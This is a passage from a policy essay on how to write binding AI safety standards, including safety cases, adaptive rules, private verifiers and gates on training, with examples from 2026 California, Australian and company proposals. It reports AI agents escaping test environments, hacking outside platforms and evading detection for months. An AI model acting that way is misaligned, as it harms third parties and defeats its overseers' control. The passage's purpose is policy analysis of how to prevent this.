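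This clause is the closest of the three to a limit in grams per mile. It sets a level for something testers can measure, and lawmakers could set that level beyond what any developer can achieve today. But it covers only the capabilities it names, so it would need additions as new dangers appeared. It also depends on tests for the capability and the safeguards, and those tests may become invalid as models change.

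### No material added risk

A third option would compare a new model with what people can already use:

> A developer may not release a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe above the risk from tools already available to the public.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The answers alarmed many people, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They concluded that the added risk from language models was unclear. Their comparison covered chatbots from 2023, so it does not settle the question for later models.

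To comply, a developer might run a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. The results of small trials would be easy to dispute. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 8 of 100 succeed with it. Allowing for chance, the model could have made no difference, or it could have roughly tripled the success rate.

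The comparison would also shift over time. If each new model added 5 percent to the risk and regulators considered 5 percent immaterial, the risk would double in about 15 releases. Lawmakers could prevent this by fixing the comparison at a certain date. Even then, the clause would be a poor way to force invention, because a developer could comply without making anything safer than what is already on the market.

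### How a safety case would carry the proof

Tests cannot show directly that a risk is as low as one in a million, so a developer would need to combine them with other evidence. It could do so in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A government could require a safety case before release or, more strictly, before training.

A safety case for the probability ceiling would start by listing the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe. The developer would then break each one into steps and estimate them separately. For a biological attack by someone using the model, with invented numbers, the estimate might look like this:

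> 5 serious attempts to misuse the model per year × 1/1,000 chance of defeating the safeguards × 1/10,000 chance of then carrying out the attack = 1 in 2,000,000 per year

The developer needs separate evidence for each number. It might use police and intelligence records for the number of attempts, tests for the safeguards, and weapons experts for the final step. Only the safeguards figure requires testing, and 3,000 test attempts without a failure could support it. The developer would have to do the same for every other route, including theft of the model, and show that the total stays below the ceiling.

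A regulator could question the multiplication, which is valid only if people who defeat the safeguards are no better than others at carrying out an attack. If they are ten times better, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, which is five times the ceiling. The developer may also have left out a route that nobody has thought of.

Participants in the 2002 workshop had seen these difficulties in other industries. So many factors can contribute to a rare disaster that nobody can simulate every scenario. A model of a building fire, for instance, needs assumptions about how people react to an alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its models and data in its own favour. Others replied that agencies have to deal with uncertainty anyway, and that with a formal risk assessment they at least do so systematically.

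A regulator could reduce the room for self-delusion by dictating how developers build their risk models. But Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead note that this can bring back many of the drawbacks of a prescriptive rule. The regulator would have to know which methods suit the technology and keep that knowledge current.

Who has to prove what therefore matters a great deal, and Coglianese treats it as a choice in the design of any performance standard. With evidence this uncertain, a developer might seldom be able to prove that a model is safe enough, and a government might seldom be able to prove that it is too dangerous. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Anthropic's bill takes a different approach.

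### What Anthropic's definition would trigger

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale described above, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts adds that the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

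The bill would also require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed. The policy framework behind the bill, which Anthropic published in June 2026, applies the rules only to developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

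A ceiling on the probability of harm needs a definition of the harm and a number for how likely it may be. The bill defines the harm, but Baker Botts mentions no number. The bill uses the definition mainly for emergencies, when the government could ask a judge to stop an AI developer from releasing a model. Without such an order, the developer could go ahead, whereas a carmaker could not sell a new car model until it had a certificate from EPA. A developer could easily avoid an order without inventing anything.

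A narrow trigger does protect developers from arbitrary decisions. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The draft bill is an early, private version and one of several that Congress is considering, so its terms may change.

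### Regulating how companies manage risk

Coglianese and Crum propose a different answer to the problem of measurement, management-based regulation, in which each company plans for its own risks and continually checks the plan. They compare this to a dog's leash, which gives the animal room to explore while someone holds the other end. They compare prescriptive rules and uniform performance tests to guardrails, and they think AI is too varied for either to cover every case.

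Their argument rests on how many things a single AI model can do. A car with AI-assisted brakes can still take the standard test for brakes, they say, because everyone knows what brakes are for. A general-purpose model may both write software and discuss someone's depression. In a companion handbook chapter, Coglianese and Crum (2025) call this "multifunctionality" and conclude that no single prescriptive rule will fit. Performance standards are also difficult to apply, because the outputs of concern may be too numerous to list, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

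Regulators have used the approach before in Australian workplaces, American mines and British railways, according to Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The evidence that it works comes mostly from other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in American states that required companies to plan for preventing it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt safety plans. Researchers could see those effects because pollution and food poisoning are common enough to count. AI catastrophes are rare, so many years could pass before anyone knew whether plans to prevent them were working.

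For AI, a company's plan might cover the system's purpose, the ways it could fail and the tests to run before release. Coglianese and Crum apply this idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark street. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. They suggest that if an outsider had reviewed the company's safety plan, that person might have asked for more testing at night.

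They also accept that companies may "go through the motions", producing paperwork without managing any risk, so regulators or other outsiders would have to audit them. They would still allow some fixed rules where a danger is well understood. A regulator could, for instance, require a chatbot to direct someone who asks about self-harm to a crisis line.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation normally assumes a company can foresee and control the risks of its own activities. A bank that uses an AI agent built on another company's model may be able to do neither. The model's developer may keep what it knows confidential or be unaware of the risk itself, and some risks arise only when several companies' systems interact. This objection applies less to a frontier developer, which can test its own models directly. But a developer that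 cannot foresee what its agents will do would find it as hard to write a convincing safety case as a useful management plan.

### Plans that nobody has to make adequate

American states that have legislated on frontier AI have mostly chosen the management-based approach. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will test for and respond to serious risks.

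ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI. It also says that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, with no external standard to stop it. ARI had an interest in finding fault with other proposals, since it published its own rival blueprint shortly afterward, in 2026. Still, the gap in these laws follows from their management-based approach, which leaves the level of safety to the company.

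Suppose a developer's framework promises two days of expert testing before each release. An auditor can confirm that the testing took place. The company has then complied, even if two days is far too little to find the dangers. ARI calls the auditor's check *compliance assurance* and distinguishes it from *adequacy assurance*, which is a check on whether the framework is good enough. Under its blueprint, private auditors could eventually do some of the compliance checks, but the government would always judge adequacy.

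John Bailey sees more merit in the state laws. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason to avoid prescribing methods, but a weaker reason to reject a rule that sets a level of safety and lets developers decide how to reach it.

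ARI would keep the developers' frameworks and add minimum federal standards that every framework must meet. The standards would cover five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The regulator would consider what has proved feasible but would not be limited to it, so it could in principle force technology by requiring more than any developer had yet achieved. However, most of the sources ARI would have the regulator use, such as developers' published commitments and existing research, describe what companies and scientists can already do.

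The blueprint does not define how safe is safe enough. The regulator would have to decide that in each area, perhaps with something like the safeguard clause above, and companies would probably dispute the answer. If a safeguard's adequacy is disputed, ARI would have the developer stop further development or deployment until someone resolves the dispute. Delay would then work against the developer, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use until a judge ordered otherwise.

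## The view that standards should be built to change

A limit on results lasts longer than a rule about equipment, but its numbers and tests can still go out of date. Some lawyers and risk analysts therefore want the law to set *adaptive standards*, rules that come with a procedure for changing them as evidence arrives. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a conference run by a Swiss centre for risk governance, starts from the same pacing problem that leads others to oppose binding rules for AI.

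Supporters can accept most of the critics' points about speed and prediction, because those points are reasons not to depend on the first version of a rule. If the law states who may change a test, on what evidence and how quickly, legislators have to be right only about the harm and the procedure. The 1970 car law took a small step in this direction by allowing a one-year suspension.

### What American agencies have managed

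In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American programmes that routinely update old rules. They use the term *planned adaptation* only for policies that combine a prior commitment to re-examine the policy from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new facts in time for that review.

They found 32 federal initiatives that sounded promising, but only five qualified. They excluded more than half because nobody could confirm that the initiative had ever operated or because it had changed nothing substantial. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies either changed rules without studying their effects or studied the effects but didn't change the rules. The highway safety regulator published a series of reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used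 them to adjust a rule.

The most developed of the five programmes covers six pollutants in outdoor air. EPA limits these separately from exhaust, and in 1977 Congress told it to review each limit every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials decide whether to recommend a new limit. For soot and other fine particles, the reviews changed what regulators measured as well as how much they allowed. EPA began with visible black smoke, moved to particles under 10 micrometres across when studies linked smaller particles to disease, and later added a limit for particles under 2.5 micrometres. A standard for AI would need the same flexibility, because researchers may discover that a test has been measuring the wrong thing.

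EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it started several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer cycle might have been good enough for air pollution, where the science moves slowly. That reasoning would not apply to AI, which changes faster.

In aviation, the process starts after an accident rather than on a set date. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to leave for a crash site at once, looks for unnoticed causes, and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics alleged that the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House had resisted the board's advice. The authorities have since adopted over 80 percent of its more than 10,000 recommendations.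 All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule.

None of the agencies had pushed for such a programme. Congress imposed the air reviews on EPA as a late addition to a bill. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. A legislature that wants regular updates to an AI standard should therefore probably make them compulsory and let outsiders sue if the agency fails to carry them out.

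Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University treat adaptation as a choice among several instruments. Harvard Kennedy School's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), the announcement of Wiener's seminar on the subject, lists periodic reviews, experiments, licences that change with experience and responses to crises. It also distinguishes adjustments that officials choose to make from automatic ones. These instruments would have very different effects on the same AI rule.

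### A cyber rule from January 2026

Suppose that in January 2026 a legislature had adopted the following:

> A developer may not release a model that can break into the official practice network unless its safeguards block at least 999 in every 1,000 expert attempts to make it do so.

The practice network is an imitation of a company's computer system, which testers attack without hurting anyone. By the autumn, models might have improved so much that every leading one could break into the network, and the test would no longer have shown which were the most dangerous.

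The second and worse fault is that the rule assumes a person will ask a released model to attack something. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, refers to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies. They sometimes worked together and in some instances went undetected for months. In November his office added that in dozens of recent incidents, models had escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The rule would not apply to a model under test, because its developer has not released it. Safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests also do little to stop an agent that attacks without being asked.

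### Reviews, triggers and delegated thresholds

The simplest remedy is a *scheduled review*, in which an agency revisits a rule on fixed dates and decides what to change. With a yearly review, the agency would have reopened the cyber rule in January 2027, months after the incidents. In The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), Bennear and Wiener propose reviewing a rule more often when conditions change quickly and there is more to learn, and less often when each review costs the agency and everyone else more.

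If AI's hacking skills change ten times as fast as the science of soot, and a review takes the same resources, the equivalent of EPA's five-year review cycle would be six months. EPA could not keep to five years with its elaborate procedure, so a review every six months would have to be much simpler. It might update the practice network and leave the required strength of the safeguards to a slower process.

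With an *automatic trigger*, lawmakers choose a measurement and a consequence in advance, so the standard can change without a new decision or hearing. For example, once any released model can break into the practice network, a harder network replaces it 60 days later. This would have fixed the outdated test quickly if someone had already built the harder network. It would not have helped with models that escaped during testing, because a trigger can respond only to what its drafters thought to measure.

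A broader trigger would open an inquiry after any serious incident, as a plane crash does. The investigators would need their own money, since an aircraft manufacturer does not pay for the safety board's inquiry into its own crash. After AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the nonprofit METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for the use of their models, and that METR ran it on credits OpenAI paid for.

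Lawmakers can also *delegate a threshold*, which lets an agency amend a particular number or definition when it sees the need. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission this power over its compute threshold. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. In the final version, the legislature keeps control of the definitions and receives yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology.

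The scope of the power delegated to an agency matters more than how fast the agency can act. An agency with power to change the numbers could have raised the cyber rule's 999 to 9,999 within weeks, but it could not have extended the rule to models still being tested unless the statute let it decide when the duty begins. With that power, officials would be choosing what to regulate, which is usually the legislature's job.

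### Rules that refer to the best available

Some rules can change without anyone amending them. A *state-of-the-art clause* requires companies to use the best methods available at the time. Engineers raise the standard by inventing better methods, and a regulator or judge later decides whether a company met it. The interim limits for cars under the 1970 Clean Air Act worked this way.

If the cyber rule had contained such a clause, and one developer had found a reliable way to confine agents during tests, its rivals would have had to adopt it. But if nobody had found one, weak confinement would have been the state of the art, and every company would have complied. The clause makes slower companies catch up with the leader but doesn't require the leader to invent anything. A company may also not know what the clause requires until a dispute is over.

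A law can also define the models it covers by comparing them with the best existing ones. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, they defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. That definition has no computation threshold that could become outdated. As a legal test it would cover too little, because a model that matched the best existing one without exceeding it would not be covered.

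Lawmakers could instead cover every general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best. This would include close rivals, but a model would leave the category when its competitors improved, even if it could still do everything it did before. For example, a 2026 model that could break into a hospital's computers might be far behind the frontier and free to download by 2028, and it could still attack any hospital that had not updated its software. A comparative definition therefore works best for duties to search for new dangers, which are likely to appear in the strongest models first. A fixed level of capability is safer for dangers that people already understand.

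### Permission for changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices whose software keeps changing submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect risk. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, but would still have to apply before using the program to diagnose another disease.

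Approving a plan for updates in advance would help AI developers, who, according to Ball, adjust their models almost every week. The developer would propose the plan, and the regulator could approve routine updates as long as a model's score on hacking tests stayed below an agreed level. A higher score, or any other change outside the plan, would require a new application.

But a medical device has a stated use, so the FDA can tell whether a change stays within it. A plan for a general-purpose model would have to include tests for skills the developer was not trying to improve, such as hacking, and someone would have to think of those tests beforehand.

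A government could also require developers to keep a safety case current for as long as they use or sell a model. New evidence against any claim in the case would require a revision. Suppose a developer's case relied on the claim that its agents could not reach the internet from a test environment. The first escape would disprove that claim, and the developer would have to stop the tests until it had repaired the safeguards and the argument, without any agency needing to rewrite a rule. But the developer may be the only one who knows about the escape, so the requirement depends on prompt and honest reporting.

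### Private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving much of this work to competing private regulators. In their *regulatory markets*, a government decides what result it wants and licenses private bodies to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these bodies but can choose which. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways to reach the government's goal, while officials supervise them and can withdraw their licences. An *independent verification organization* has a similar role. It is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems for risk.

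Private verifiers could pay more than a government agency and adopt new testing tools sooner, which would address Ball's worry that a central regulator would fall behind. For the cyber rule, the legislature might say only that no model may gain unauthorised access to anyone's computers, whether or not a user asked it to. A verifier would turn that into tests, and after the first escape from a test environment, it could add a test for escapes within days, without waiting for an official to change a regulation.

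The government still has to assess how good the verifiers are. If it licensed private regulators to reduce car crashes, it could count the crashes among each regulator's clients and revoke the licenses of the worst performers. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so officials would have to judge the verifiers by their methods, which takes much of the expertise the government was supposed to no longer need.

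California has now put part of the idea into law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September the governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 813, written before legislators amended the bill, auditors would check whether a system met the state's legal requirements, while the verification organizations would in effect be "super-auditors", able to judge whether it went well beyond them.

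Stan reports that SB 813 provided for the state to certify verifiers by 2028. The governor's September order set earlier deadlines, giving California's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to carry out the provisions on auditors. Verifiers may be able to change a test in days, but if the agency waits until its deadline, the criteria for choosing them will be published sixteen months after the imaginary cyber rule.

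### California's proposals of November 2026

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and in November the agency delivered *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Hadfield. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main change is that the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

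Under California's proposal, licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and continually assess each major developer, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by the Anadolu news agency. The verifiers would have sufficient access to each developer's models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Hadfield and Clark proposed a similar division of labour, in which the government chooses the goal and private bodies choose how to test for it. California's proposal would also close the gap in the imaginary cyber rule, because the duties would begin long before release.

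The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would take effect in the meantime. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This resembles how the aviation industry learns from crashes, although new guidance does not by itself change a binding standard. The report also recommends that the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

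California's current law is much weaker than the proposals, which are not binding and need legislation.

| | Law in November 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | Developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Framework for verifiers and registry of auditors, with the details due in 2027 | Continuing tests by licensed verifiers become compulsory |
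| Serious incidents | Developers report within 15 days | Developers report within 48 hours, and more kinds of incident count |
| Emergencies | The state cannot order an immediate shutdown | The state can order one, with court review afterwards |

CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which makes adoption of the baseline standards less certain. Even if legislators adopt them, the standards will force developers to improve their technology only if the state sets them above what the leading developers can already do.

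### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies operating in the country. On the same day it released a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

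- maintain security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change.

The last duty would legally require companies to adapt as standards change. If the standard for confining agents changed, a developer would have to change its practice too, without parliament having to pass another act. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, would supply expertise and follow global standards as they develop.

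The whole plan is still a proposal. The government has not published a draft bill, a starting date or the thresholds for which companies the law would cover. It describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, which again defines the category relative to the best models. Piper Alderman points out that the final law might base coverage on computation, capability, revenue or something else. The announcement also does not specify how a company would have to respond to an updated standard, or how soon. Having to consider new standards would be much less demanding for a developer than having to meet them by a deadline.

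### Capture, uncertainty and democratic control

Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they test choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. A verifier could gain clients by being lenient, and a developer might never have to explain why it switched verifiers.

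To address this problem, California's advisers would let the state revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or technical competence, CalMatters reports. They also suggested that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that a strict one would not lose business. Assignment seems the stronger protection, because it removes the reason for leniency, while revocation only punishes leniency after someone notices it. But the state can assign or dismiss verifiers freely only if there are enough good ones, and Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The field is also small. Since they finished their report on California's law, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services.

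Companies complain instead that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) treats this as a serious concern because the rule of law depends partly on people being able to plan. It also cites the legal scholar Aaron Nielson's argument that some rigidity in regulation is useful. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies may even prefer a bad rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their business plans.

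At the IRGC (2014) conference on risk regulation, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University described his group's proposal for regulating underground carbon dioxide storage. A standing committee would collect experience from around the world, and EPA would revise its standard as needed every eight years. An industry group was alarmed and asked for certainty. It accepted the plan once the researchers explained that a revision would change the general framework but leave existing operating licences alone, except where there was a major risk.

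That compromise might have a smaller drawback for AI. A carbon storage site operates for decades, so an old licence can keep an old standard in force for a long time, whereas developers replace their leading models much faster. But the exception would probably matter more. If testers found in June that a model released in March could hack hospitals, few people would want its developer held only to the March standard. And a developer that had already published the model's weights could not bring every copy up to the new standard. Keeping companies willing to invest in inventions when the requirement may change before they finish is a harder problem than letting them plan their paperwork.

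Adaptive standards also move decisions away from elected legislators. Defenders usually reply that the legislature still sets the goal, an agency sets the level in public, and verifiers only choose the tests. But changing a test can also change the level. The new test for cars apparently changed the carbon monoxide limit without a vote in Congress. With AI, an easier practice network could weaken a rule in the same way, and the public might not be able to see it, because tests may be kept secret to stop developers from training their models to pass them. Giving regulators the unredacted results, as California's report recommends, would at least let public officials notice. A legislature could also let verifiers tighten tests on their own but require the agency to approve any test change that makes compliance easier.

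Parson's caution about irreversible damage is harder to answer. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* gives the same warning about adaptive management, the trial-and-correction method that environmental agencies use for rivers and forests. Any mechanism that updates a rule only after an incident or new evidence allows some harm before the rule improves. That is tolerable when the harm is a break-in that a company can repair, but not when it is an engineered epidemic.

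However, an adaptive rule can start out strict. EPA has loosened some limits and tightened others in its air reviews, and an AI standard could relax its initial conditions as developers showed that they could control the risk. Early mistakes would then delay developers instead of harming the public.

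## The view that development should wait for the standard

An adaptive rule that starts out strict already makes developers wait for some evidence of safety. Some people would apply the same principle to development itself, so that nobody could train a more capable model, use it internally or release it before showing that it was safe enough. Supporters of such a rule, called a *gate*, need not worry that AI will outpace it. If officials took a year to write a good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, the models that needed the test would be delayed by a year.

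Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become the best-known advocate of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

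### A gate instead of a deadline

The 1970 car law also had a gate, since no model could go on sale without an EPA certificate. But until the deadline, EPA certified cars against older, looser limits, so carmakers kept selling millions of cars a year while their engineers worked on the converter. Nobody expected the government to shut down the industry, so it would have to postpone the deadline if no carmaker could comply. A carmaker could even cite its lack of a solution as grounds for suspending the deadline. Under a gate for AI, a developer without a solution would have to wait, which gives it a strong reason to find one.

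The threat is also more credible for AI. A developer whose new model failed could keep selling its existing ones, whereas a carmaker without certificates would have had no new cars to sell. Still, regulators would face great pressure to approve models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected a single frontier training run to cost billions of dollars before long. A company with that much idle hardware would lobby hard for an easier test.

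### Before training, internal use or release

Only an approval requirement that applies before training could stop a dangerous model from being created, and so from being stolen or escaping. Belfield suggests introducing one gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, and eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. But the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and Belfield notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Approval before training would also miss later improvements, such as letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

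A gate before internal use would let testers examine the finished model before the company used it to write software or help design its successor. But they would be too late to prevent anything that went wrong during training, and the model could still be stolen while it waited for approval. Testing is also risky. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, the kind of test a developer would have to run before asking for approval.

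A gate before release most closely resembles EPA's certificate. It covers misuse by customers, and it is the last chance to stop a developer from publishing weights that nobody can recall. In Belfield's version, a dissatisfied regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. However, a company could spend months using an unreleased model to build a better one. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, would apparently accept that. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

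### Who is asking for what

"Pacing the Frontier" was the title of a July 2026 letter before Amodei used the phrase in a September essay. The essay proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon followed.

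In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The proposal is much stronger than Anthropic's own draft bill, which would let a judge halt a model's release or use, but only in an emergency.

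Amodei also wants a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that people stay involved. California's advisers have proposed a similar power, which would let the state cap both the development and the use of such systems. The Governor describes the danger as a model that designs its own successor "without human input". If the definition covered only systems built with no human involvement, a company could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each step, even if the engineer had no time to understand what the AI had done.

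OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and in November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits could change as safety techniques improved. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce them.

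### A limit measured by prediction

A gate for training needs a measurement that developers can take while a model is still being built. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual form is its logarithm:

> log-perplexity = −(average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of one half.

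The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later OpenAI model that scored about 0.76 began answering long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

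A gate could therefore stop developers at, say, 0.70 until they had a better way to monitor their models. Pachocki suggests a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Unlike a list of known harms, such a limit could cover dangers that nobody has identified. It may also be better than a compute threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

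But perplexity, like compute thresholds, can miss gains in capability. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own warning that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity score. Companies also test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. At most, developers could use perplexity to decide when to stop and look for new dangers. They would still need other tests to decide whether it was safe to continue.

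### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the first pause in the table, which affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Anthropic measures.

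| What the company stopped | For how long | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's own decision |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date when announced | OpenAI's confidence that it had added enough safeguards |
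| Anthropic, November: pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next models | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse |
| Anthropic: use of a new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days after training | The end of the 14 days |

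OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic says that no incident caused its November delay, although it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer. It has since been moving more than 100 people from improving its models to safety and security work.

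The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop training and stay in business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though investors may have had other reasons to buy. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A common standard would ease that problem by stopping every company at the same point.

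These were still weaker than a gate, because each company set its own condition and judged for itself whether it had met it. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not depend on evidence. If researchers find nothing in two weeks because they had too little time, the company can still use the model. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says it may become longer.

### If the test is poor, or nobody can pass

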